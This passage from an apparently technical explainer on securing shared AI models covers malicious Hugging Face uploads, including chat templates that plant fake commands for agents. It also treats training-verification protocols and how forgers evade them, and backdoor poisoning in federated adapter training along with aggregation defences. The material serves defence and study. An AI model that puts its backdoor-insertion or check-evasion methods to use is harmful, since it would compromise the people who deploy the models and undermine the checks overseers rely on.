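Hubs also scan uploads. Hugging Face displays scan results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI had completed 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories. Its scanner looks for code that runs when a file loads, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations when the model runs. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which malicious pickle files evaded such tools. The scanners aren't designed to find a backdoor that exists only in the trained weights.

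By January 2026, Protect AI's database listed 16,977 flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code, across more than 5,000 projects. Developers had fine-tuned at least 419 models from flagged ones and used flagged models in over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. A flag doesn't prove that a model has been used in an attack, but some of the derived models inherited the unsafe file format.

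### Three cases from 2026

In May 2026 an attacker uploaded an imitation of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released the month before to remove personal information from text. The Hacker News (2026), citing an investigation by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other files.

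The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the model look trustworthy, so the download count doesn't show how many people were infected. Hugging Face disabled the imitation, and HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script. A signature would have helped only users who knew which identity to expect, because the attackers could have added a valid signature under the imitation's own name.

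The second case involved Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models that people download about seven million times a month. One of its settings is supposed to stop a model's own code from running without the user's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three serious flaws, found by Zafran Security, that could let a malicious repository bypass this setting. Two scored 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and the third scored 7.5.

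The flaws all arose because the library performed its safety check at one point and loaded the code at another. In one case an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the point where the code loads. The same principle applies to signatures, so recipients should download a specific version, verify its signature and load that exact copy without fetching it from the hub again.

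Düzgün found the third case by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan turned up five malicious GGUF models from two sources, with 2,428 downloads in total. In one campaign, the attacker had hidden a remote-control program for Windows after the weights in two models. On the day of the scan, the attacker rewrote the models' chat templates so that their answers would tell users to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who had reviewed only the earlier template would have missed the change, but comparing digests would have revealed it. In the other campaign, the attacker left the weights unchanged and put a backdoor in the template. When the user wrote a particular phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction for models that can run commands.

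Five in 3.27 million is one repository in about 655,000, but this is not the rate of malicious models on the hub, because the published findings cover only GGUF files with particular kinds of tampering. Protect AI's much larger count covers other formats and includes models that are merely unsafe. The report also has a single author, who offers a free tool for detecting these attacks, and download counts do not measure how many people were harmed.

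### What the cyber agencies recommend

Cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint guidance on AI from outside suppliers. New Zealand's copy, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, recommends choosing reputable suppliers that disclose their training data and safety tests, and treating everything from the web as untrusted.

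The agencies recommend file formats that contain only weights and can't execute code. Organisations should check digests and signatures, scan for malicious content, and keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. They should test each new version and continue testing after deployment. The agencies also recommend monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, since unusual answers can be a sign of a backdoor.

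According to the guidance, digests and signatures don't reveal tampering that happened before publication. It can be hard to verify how well scanners work, and the agencies advise users to assess the tools themselves before relying on them. The agencies also report that malicious files continued to get past hub security checks in 2025.

One of the agencies' recommendations conflicts with the others in practice. The agencies suggest that pruning a model (removing some of its weights), compressing it or fine-tuning it can disrupt hidden malware, though this often reduces performance. Changing a received adapter in any of these ways also changes its digest, so the maker's signature and test results no longer apply to it. A recipient that wants to make such a change should keep the original, record the change, sign the new version itself and test it from the beginning.

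The easiest useful rule for the consortium would be to accept only safetensors adapters and plain configuration files. An adapter for summarising letters doesn't need its own code or chat template. All ten members could use one template, signed once and listed in the register, and reject any adapter folder that contains another.

### Inferring ancestry without a record

When a model has no record of its origin, or the record may be false, an investigator can try to trace it by comparing the model's behaviour with that of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent.

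The tester sends T short random prompts to the suspected parent f and the model in question g, and compares the first token of each answer. Their similarity is the share of prompts on which the tokens match:

μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is a prompt, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The prompts avoid famous phrases and other text that almost any model would continue in the same way. A high μ is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated models can also agree. The tester also compares g with control models that are not its parents, and concludes that f is the parent only if f matches g significantly better than every control does. For example, if g matches f on 640 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 410, the gap is far too large to be chance.

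Nikolić and colleagues evaluated this test on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the models it flagged as derived really were (its precision), and it flagged 80% to 90% of all derived models (its recall). Precision depends on how common derived models are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models derive from a particular base. If the test flags 85 of them and seven other models, its precision is 92%. If only ten of the 1,000 were derived, the same error rates would give about eight or nine correct flags and eight false ones. A positive result is therefore a good reason to ask for records but does not prove that a model was derived.

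The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Someone who knows how it works might alter a model's answers to hide the resemblance, and heavy fine-tuning could hide it by accident. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies ancestry testing to image models whose owners deny using an adapter or a known base, but it also assumes that the owners used the standard adapter method. Developers can also build identifying marks into a model before release, as unusual behaviour or as patterns in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), making these marks survive later modification is an unsolved problem.

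Working out what an adapter was trained on is harder still. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports some success in inferring the general subject of the training data, but from only 36 main training runs on one model with 0.8 billion weights. When the method used the adapter's weights, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from chance. It had scored 100% in a pilot, but a control showed that it was recognising datasets it had already encountered, not their subjects. A recipient couldn't rely on this method to check a hospital's statement that it had trained only on discharge letters.

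A recipient with complete weights can test some claims about a model's ancestry directly. Suppose a member sends a full model and says it is the consortium's base plus a rank-16 adapter. The recipient can subtract the base weights from the new ones and examine each of the 64 matrices the adapter should have changed. Apart from small rounding errors, each difference should have rank at most 16, and all the other matrices should be identical to the base. If either check fails, the member either started from another model or made changes it didn't report.

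## Checking how an update was trained

Suppose a hospital in the invented consortium signs a statement that it trained its adapter on 8,000 discharge letters with an agreed program. The statement could be false, because the hospital might have added other text, skipped half the training or edited the weights afterwards. The other members could repeat the training and compare the results, but they would need the letters, which the hospital can't send them. For a large model, repeating the training would also cost as much as the original run.

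Most research on this problem concerns large models and tries to reduce the computation that checking requires. For an adapter that takes an hour to train, the amount of computation matters much less than the privacy of the data.

### From proof of learning to proof of training data

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof of learning for settling disputes about who had trained a model. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and records which data it used between them. If someone else claims the model, a verifier re-runs the training between a few pairs of successive checkpoints to see whether the earlier one leads to the later one. Inventing such a history from the final weights alone should take a thief at least as much work as training a model honestly.

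Attackers found ways to forge a training history with less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two of them. A forger can begin the fake history with supposedly random weights that are really close to the stolen model's, or can construct or reorder training examples so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction. Proof of learning was also meant to withstand only forgers who use less computing power than the original trainer, but someone lying about their own training data may be willing to use more.

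Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, called proof of training data. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, code, settings, and checkpoints. The verifier has to decide whether the training it describes produced the final weights.

The protocol prevents the trainer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order for the data. Both depend on a random seed s, which the trainer has to calculate from the data before training:

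s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a function that computes digests, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the digests end to end, and r is a number the trainer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one example gives a different seed and therefore a different order. If a forger alters an example to push the weights in a useful direction, the change reshuffles all the examples, and the altered one no longer comes up at the intended point in training. An adapter starts from a public base model, so recipients could check most of its starting point directly. The seed would have to fix only the order of the letters and the random starting values of the matrix A.

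The verifier next tests every segment, meaning the training between two neighbouring checkpoints, without re-running it. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is unusually good at predicting text on which it has just trained, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure the advantage as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

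If M for one letter rises from −0.05 to 0.14 between two checkpoints, the model probably trained on that letter in between. One letter is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. Suppose it samples 100 letters that the hospital says it used in one segment and compares each letter's rise in M with the median rise across the whole training set. If the hospital had lied about which letters it used, about 50 of the 100 rises should be above the median, and the chance of 65 or more would be about 0.2%.

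Finally, the verifier re-runs a random selection of segments and any that look suspicious, for instance because the weights changed more than usual or the loss on held-out text jumped.

Choi and colleagues tried several false claims on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens:

- The trainer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, to hide what the second model learned before the join. The weights jump at that point, and the model shows no memory of the text from earlier segments.
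- The trainer disguises the jump by blending the two models into a series of intermediate checkpoints. These show no sign of having learned from the text in their segments.
- The trainer claims more data than it used. The tests could distinguish a complete segment from one with 5% of its data missing.
- The trainer adds undisclosed data. The memory test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the extra text. But when the researchers added 5% of programming code to a single segment, the weights changed more than usual and a re-run exposed the addition.

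The tests miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and very small direct changes to the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use either to insert a backdoor. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

They estimate that verification takes as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, but this covers only the tests that the verifier runs on every segment. Re-running a fifth of the segments would add about 20%. The verifier also sees all the data, weights and code, so the consortium would have to show the letters to an outsider. The checkpoints are sensitive too, because Guo and colleagues extracted more private text from a model when they could compare successive versions of it.

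### The odds of catching a forged segment

Suppose the hospital's transcript has 100 segments and a verifier re-runs 20 of them at random. If the hospital forged one segment, the chance of catching it is 20%. If it forged five, the chance that all five escape is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

so the verifier catches at least one of them 68% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take 45 re-runs, or 95 re-runs if the hospital forged only one segment.

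Random checks therefore work much better against a trainer who cuts corners throughout than against a saboteur who needs only a short stretch of training. A backdoor may take only a small number of poisoned examples. Random checks also require the trainer to commit to its checkpoints before the segments are selected. If the hospital knew the selection in advance, it could train those 20 segments honestly and forge the rest. It could commit by publishing one digest that covers all the checkpoints.

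### When honest re-runs disagree

Two computers can get slightly different weights from the same data and code, even when nobody cheats, because computers round numbers as they add them. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it gets 101. Different models of chip add the thousands of numbers behind each output in different orders, and the resulting differences carry over into every later training step.

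A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which leaves room for an attacker to make small changes. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tried to leave as little room as possible. They considered a company that pays an untrusted cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The check has four steps:

1. Before the job starts, the company or someone acting for it runs a short piece of honest training on different chips and measures how far the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten kinds of graphics processor from Nvidia and AMD. They recorded the differences as percentiles and set the limits at three times those values.
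2. The provider trains the model, saves checkpoints and posts a digest of them on a blockchain.
3. A random draw picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, and a committee re-runs them.
4. The committee calculates the gradient at its own end point and at the provider's, using the same data. It rejects the work if the differences exceed the limit at any percentile.

Proof of learning compares weights, usually by measuring a single overall distance between them. Su and colleagues argue that this distance can miss a change concentrated in a few weights, and that ordinary training operations can shrink the traces of tampering before they reach the weights.

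They tested this with an attacker who adds a little of a second gradient to the normal one:

G = G_normal + λ × G_target

The second gradient pushes the model towards wrong answers chosen by the attacker, who uses the largest λ that will pass the check. With no check, the attack changed 86 of 100 selected predictions by Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights. When the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, the attacker could change all the selected predictions under a weight-distance check alone, but none under the gradient check. In another test, the attack succeeded on all ten targets but changed overall accuracy by only 0.024 percentage points, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed it.

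The zero success rate applies only to intervals that the committee re-runs. In the recommended setting, five committee members each re-run 5% of the intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. A provider who tampers with a single interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to make cheating unprofitable, about $493 in their worked example. That might deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but it would hardly deter a saboteur.

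The design also requires an honest majority on the committee and gives the committee access to the training data. More importantly for a consortium, the company that orders the training supplies the data and settings, and the check shows whether the provider followed those instructions. A hospital that contributes an adapter, however, chooses its own data.

Another approach is to have several servers train copies of the same model, then use a statistical test to look for a copy that behaves differently. Su and colleagues tried a version called RTTD on Qwen3-4B, with one attacker and six honest servers. The attacker still changed 64% of the selected predictions. Training seven copies takes roughly seven times the computing power, and every server needs the data, so the approach would suit a public dataset much better than medical letters.

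### Checks on the trainer's own machine

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking to the trainer's computer so that the training data can stay there. A companion program follows the training and writes a signed record of every update. Each record contains digests of the data and compact summaries of the weights before and after the update. It also contains a digest of the previous record, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain.

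To summarise a weight matrix θ, the program multiplies it by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q and takes a digest of the result. If someone alters a few weights between two updates, θ × Q will almost certainly change. An attacker can keep the product the same only by changing many weights, which is easier to catch in other checks. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights and could not meaningfully alter its answers without the change showing up in the summary or harming the model's ordinary performance.

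After each update, the program makes a random choice, with a 1% chance of re-running that update immediately. The trainer can't predict the choice. If k updates are false, the chance of re-running at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^k

This gives a 1% chance of detection for one false update, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In the tests, the system almost always caught added data at the levels earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But the tests spread the extra data evenly over the run, and a saboteur could concentrate it in a few updates.

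For the largest model tested, which had 2.02 billion weights, recording and checking increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. Recipients can verify the record on one processor core without repeating the training.

The main weakness is the companion program, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make it hard to understand and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. A determined attacker with unlimited access to the machine might do either. Liu and Sharma describe a cryptographic alternative that would remove this assumption, but their speed figures are for the scrambled program.

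The record could also reveal too much about a hospital's patients. It contains fingerprints of short runs of text, so that anyone can check whether a known passage was in the training data. This helps show whether a developer trained on the questions of a public test. But an insurer with a copy of a discharge letter could use it to confirm that the letter was in the dataset, with far more certainty than the statistical attacks on adapters allow. Someone could even try a standard sentence with different diagnoses and see which version matches. A hospital would have to withhold these fingerprints from the recipients, who could then no longer search the data themselves.

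### Monitoring strangers during an open run

In an open training run that splits the model into stages, no contributor has a complete transcript to submit. Each receives intermediate results from the previous stage, processes them and passes them on. One bad result can spoil the work of every later stage, possibly before anyone has time to re-run a sample.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, addressed this problem for Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora. They placed trusted computers between the stages to compare each contributor's results with a running average of recent ones:

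mₜ = β × mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × (average result at step t)

With β at 0.9, the latest step counts for 10% of the average. The trusted computers use four measures of distance, including the share of numbers with the wrong sign. They ban a contributor immediately for an extreme result or after five milder violations, with some forgiveness for a long run of good behaviour. Nobody has to repeat the work, and the monitoring computers can use ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal.

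The largest test used a model with 4 billion weights and 176 contributors. The system caught 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the contributors it flagged were attackers. The final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 in a run without attacks. In tests on a smaller model, the system missed every attacker who reversed the signs of some or all of the numbers in the gradients passed back between stages. These attacks did fairly little damage, raising the loss from about 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99.

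The method assumes that fewer than half of the contributors at each stage are hostile, that the first and last stages are run honestly, and that everyone behaves honestly during an initial period. Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a formula for how many attackers a run can tolerate if it assigns contributors to stages at random. With 16 stages of 16 contributors each, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every stage has an honest majority, provided that no more than 19 of the 256 contributors are attackers. With only eight contributors per stage, as in most of the tests, the formula gives no guarantee.

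SENTINEL is meant to stop people from disrupting training. Its argument that undetected attackers do little harm is about the model's loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. SENTINEL also does not check where the training data came from.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The hospital would first publish a digest of its letters. It would then express every training step as a set of equations, such as

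new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

together with the equations that produce the gradient from the letters and the base model. From these it would compute a proof that it has letters matching the digest and that all the equations hold. Recipients could check the proof without seeing a letter or trusting the hospital's computer. They would still have to trust the cryptography and the software that turns training into equations.

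Creating the proof takes a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system called zkDL that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 13 minutes per update. An adapter's small size doesn't solve this problem, because calculating its gradient still requires running the letters through the whole base model.

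*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures for adapters. The method combines the proofs of individual steps into one final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a recipient can check in less than 0.2 seconds. Creating the proof took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step for adapters of rank 8 and 16, with text of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 steps would take 14 to 26 hours, which a hospital could accept for an adapter it releases a few times a year.

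Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Akgül and colleagues had to replace some of the usual calculations with approximations. The approximations increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The timing figures need independent confirmation before a consortium relies on them. Much of the paper's survey of earlier work covers unrelated topics, such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals, which reduces confidence in the paper.

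Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of training is possible for the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe this work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware, so it is better evidence that the approach is worth researching than that it is ready to use.

### Hardware attestation

A hospital could also train its adapter inside a hardware enclave and send the other members the processor's attestation, a signed statement that could include digests of the program, the base model, the letters and the finished adapter. This should be much faster than constructing a zero-knowledge proof, since the processor just does the ordinary calculations.

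Recipients would have to trust the chip maker and its protection against tampering. Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI programs running in such hardware. An attestation also covers only what the program was designed to measure. If the program recorded its own code but not a digest of the letters, for example, the hospital could have given it any data. Akgül and colleagues point out that hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a trainer used or whether the updates followed the rules.

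In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a version for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. Built-in software on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory, and the hardware would attest that this software was running. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a training transcript that explains each snapshot. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could train on undeclared machines.

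This design is high-level and untested, and many chips already in use lack the security features it requires. Shavit also excludes small-scale training, because monitoring it would mean policing people's personal computers. He acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing model can cause serious harm, but his system wouldn't detect someone training an adapter on a few consumer graphics cards.

### Honest training on harmful data

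At best, all of these methods can confirm only that the contributor followed the declared process. If an outsider has slipped 50 poisoned letters into the hospital's archive, the hospital can commit to all 8,000 letters, train exactly as it promised and still produce an adapter with a backdoor. The re-runs will match, and a zero-knowledge proof will be valid. The proof even makes the poisoned letters harder to find if it means that nobody outside the hospital reads them.

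Somebody therefore has to inspect the data as well. An inspector with legal access who reads 200 letters at random has about a 72% chance of reading at least one of the 50 poisoned ones, but might not recognise it, since an odd phrase may be all that sets it apart. Comparing the letters with the hospital's patient records would catch invented patients, but not a small addition to a genuine letter.

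For an adapter, the same inspector could repeat the whole training run at the hospital on a computer that the consortium supplies, so the letters never leave the building. If the run takes an hour, the inspector doesn't need to sample segments. The inspector would use the agreed program and seed, allow for small numerical differences, and confirm that the data match the digest the hospital published beforehand. The other members would have to trust the inspector, but they wouldn't need an obfuscated program or days of cryptographic computation.

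Choi and colleagues also suggest using their method to confirm that a developer carried out required safety training. The consortium could supply 500 examples of refusing harmful requests and require every member to include them when training an adapter. Re-running the training would show whether the hospital had used them, but not whether they were enough to preserve the model's refusals.

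## Combining updates when a contributor may be hostile

Checks on training can miss a harmful update, so a consortium that merges its members' updates has to limit the damage any one member can do. How well it does this depends largely on the rule it uses to merge the updates.

### The plain average

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues name federated averaging as the most widely used rule. Let θₜ be the shared model's weights at the start of round t, and θᵢ the weights that contributor i has after training on its own data. The new shared model is

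θₜ₊₁ = Σ αᵢ × θᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1

Every contributor starts from θₜ, so this is the same as averaging the updates, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θₜ, and adding the result to the old model. The shares αᵢ can be equal or depend on how much data each contributor reports. Using reported data lets a contributor gain influence by exaggerating. If nine hospitals truthfully report 8,000 letters each and a tenth claims 80,000, the tenth gets 53% of the weight.

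One contributor can also dominate an average in which every contributor has equal weight. Suppose the hypothetical consortium combines its members' adapters by averaging each number in them. For one of those numbers, nine members submit 0.10 and the tenth submits 10. The average is (9 × 0.10 + 10) / 10 = 1.09, almost eleven times the value the nine submitted. The median, or middle value, is still 0.10. If the coordinator first caps every value at 0.20, the average is 0.11.

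*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) showed that one participant could overwrite the shared model with a backdoored version in a single round. The backdoored model then produced the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appeared.

### Rules that limit a hostile update

Norm clipping does to whole updates what differential privacy does to single gradients. The coordinator shortens any update whose length, ‖Δ‖, is greater than a limit C:

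Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Clipping doesn't require an assumption about how many contributors are hostile, but the possible damage grows with their number. If k of N contributors are hostile and clipping limits each update to length C, the hostile updates can add at most kC/N to the length of the average. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so it doesn't stop a backdoor that needs only a short update.

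The coordinate median is calculated separately for each weight. The coordinator sorts the submitted values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of values is even. This works if fewer than half of the contributors are hostile. However, the values chosen for different weights may come from different contributors, so the result can be a mixture that nobody trained.

To compute a trimmed mean, the coordinator drops the b highest and b lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The number b must be at least as large as the number of hostile contributors and less than half of N.

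Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates:

1. The coordinator sets f, the largest number of hostile contributors it expects.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the N − f − 2 nearest other updates.
3. It uses the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

Krum requires N, the number of members, to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the maximum number of hostile members. A group of ten can therefore tolerate at most three. In that case, Krum scores each update by its total distance from its five nearest neighbours. At most two of a hostile update's neighbours can come from other hostile members, so at least three are honest, and the update can't get a low total just by resembling the other hostile ones.

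The table applies these rules to ten values for a single weight, with the clipping limit at 0.20, b at 2 and f at 3. Values not mentioned in a column heading are 0.10.

| Rule | One hostile value of 10 | Three hostile values of 10 | Six hostile values of 10 | Three honest values of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.09 | 3.07 | 6.04 | 0.19 |
| Clipping, then averaging | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
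| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 1.75 | 6.70 | 0.15 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |

The trimmed mean fails with three attackers because b allows for only two. The median and Krum fail completely once the attackers have a majority. Clipping looks better here than it would in practice, because a real limit applies to the length of the whole adapter, so an update can stay within it and still change a few weights a lot.

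FLAME combines several of these ideas in three steps, as described in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The coordinator first groups updates by direction and drops those that deviate strongly. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, and finally adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. The first step is safe only if honest contributors are the majority, since otherwise the largest group may be the attackers.

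### Honest members with unusual data

In the last column of the table, three honest hospitals send larger updates than the others, perhaps because they treat different patients. The plain average partly reflects these updates, but the median and Krum give the same result as if the three hospitals had sent nothing unusual. The coordinator can see only how far apart the updates are, so it doesn't know what any contributor intended.

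Suppose the two consortium members in one of the smaller countries write their discharge letters in a language that none of the others use. Their adapters make large changes to the weights that matter for this language, but the other eight adapters barely touch them, so the median change to each of those weights is close to zero. The combined adapter therefore summarises letters in that language little better than the base model does, even though both hospitals trained honestly and did their share of the work.

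Filtering can therefore exclude the members who most need a shared model to take account of their patients. According to Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, unequal data also undermine robust aggregation (the general name for rules like these) and make it easier for attackers to exploit skewed updates. A hostile update is harder to detect when honest updates vary widely.

If the consortium compared only members with similar data and the two hospitals that share a language disagreed, no majority rule could settle which one was at fault. The consortium would do better to have a person review the adapters that the filter marks as unusual before anyone discards them. That is practical for ten adapters a few times a year, but not for hundreds of updates an hour.

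### Evidence from language models

Much of the early work on these defences used image classifiers or small models. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested language models with 7 billion weights and only honest participants. Over 100 rounds, ten participants trained rank-4 adapters to answer general-knowledge questions. Some of the training data contained a backdoor, as could happen if the participants had all downloaded material from an untrustworthy public source.

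When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across all ten participants, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by comparing the backdoor to a signal. If ten updates all contain the same push towards the backdoor, averaging leaves it at full strength. Ten unrelated pushes of the same size partly cancel, and their average is only about a third as long (1/√10). The researchers measured the signal as

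BSNR = ‖part of the combined update in the backdoor's direction‖² / ‖the rest‖²

This ratio rose quickly at first, peaked and then declined. Once a model has learned a backdoor, the poisoned examples barely change the weights any further, and the affected updates come to resemble clean ones. A coordinator that starts inspecting updates late in training may therefore find nothing. Nor can a coordinator use the ratio to detect poisoning, because calculating it requires knowing which participants have poisoned data.

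In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and another method, FreqFed, kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. These results are more favourable than their description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. FreqFed converts the weights into frequency components, as audio software does with sound, and keeps the largest group of similar updates. Both methods reduced accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and both failed when most participants had poisoned data. The main tests also gave every participant similar data, which makes an unusual update easier to spot.

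In the hypothetical consortium, six honest hospitals using the same poisoned public dataset could therefore defeat a defence that would have stopped three saboteurs. Members should tell one another which outside datasets they use, because counting untrustworthy members would not reveal this risk.

Chen and colleagues compared their own method, FedGraph, with FLAME and FreqFed in tests where up to four of the ten participants were hostile and poisoned half of their own data. The tests used five kinds of backdoor and three models with about 7 billion weights.

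FedGraph relies on an observation about attackers, which is that those who share a goal tend to send unusually similar updates. For each pair of updates, the coordinator calculates the cosine similarity:

similarity = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ × ‖Δⱼ‖)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. The coordinator links every pair of participants whose similarity is above 0.8 and describes each participant by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. A clustering program then looks for a majority with similar numbers, and the coordinator drops the participants outside it.

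In one FedGraph example, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, while the six honest participants had no links. A single attacker, with no accomplices to resemble, would also have had no links and would have looked just like the honest participants. Attackers who know about FedGraph could also try to make their updates less alike.

In the main detection test, FedGraph caught 95.5% of hostile updates and wrongly dropped 2.3% of honest ones, while FLAME caught 15.9% and wrongly dropped 49.5%. With six honest and four hostile participants, FLAME would on average have kept about 3.0 honest updates and 3.4 hostile ones, raising the hostile share from 40% to 53%. FreqFed did about as badly, so using either filter in this test was worse than using none.

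FreqFed failed here but succeeded in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different attacks, tasks and divisions of the data, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but a consortium shouldn't choose a defence based on one published test.

Chen and colleagues' claim that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10% is too strong. In attacks meant to make a model mislabel the sentiment of film reviews, the success rate was still 29% to 50%. However, the models made these errors about as often without the trigger, so most of the errors probably came from poor classification rather than the backdoor. FedGraph was also less reliable when the data were very unequal. Against one attack, it caught only 56% of hostile updates and wrongly dropped 15% of honest ones. The data in these tests differed mainly in text length, and differences between hospitals' patients or languages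 could be harder to handle.

Adding noise was not enough by itself to block the backdoors and keep the model usable. Enough noise to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 3 blocked all five backdoors but made the model's answers nonsensical. With the smaller amount that FLAME adds, one attack still succeeded 87% of the time.

### Averaging the two halves of an adapter

An adapter's effect depends on the product of its two matrices, B × A. To save work, many federated systems average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiply the two averages. This gives a different result from averaging the products.

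If each matrix were a single number, one hospital might have B = 2 and A = 2, and another B = −2 and A = −2. Both products are 4, so the adapters do the same thing and their average should be 4. But averaging the B values and the A values separately gives 0 for each, so the combined adapter does nothing.

For N members, multiplying the separate averages gives

B̄ × Ā = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢ × Aⱼ

With ten members, this sum contains 100 products, and 90 of them pair one member's B with another member's A, combinations that nobody trained or tested.

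The coordinator also creates a security gap if it checks the two kinds of matrix separately, because the change to the model depends on their product. For example, the row (1, 1) times the column (1, −1) is 0, while the same row times the column (1, 1) is 2. A check on length alone would not distinguish the two columns, since their lengths are equal. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that hostile members could keep both matrices within the normal range while their product changed the model in a harmful way. Three standard detectors caught at most 1.2% of the attacks. The paper's text and results are inconsistent about how much harm the attack did, so the paper is better evidence that such checks can fail than of how serious the consequences would be.

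Dong and colleagues suggest checking the product as well, though they did not test this defence and warn that it gives up some of the efficiency of adapters. Multiplied out, one member's adapter in the invented consortium would have 64 × 16,777,216 numbers, or about 1.07 billion, and take up 2.1 gigabytes instead of 17 megabytes. But the coordinator doesn't need to write out all these numbers to measure the product's length or compare two products, because both calculations can use tables of only 16 by 16:

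(B₁ × A₁) · (B₂ × A₂) = trace(B₁ᵀ × B₂ × A₂ × A₁ᵀ)

The trace is the sum of a square table's diagonal entries. The coordinator could use this formula to apply clipping, Krum or FedGraph to the adapters' real effects.

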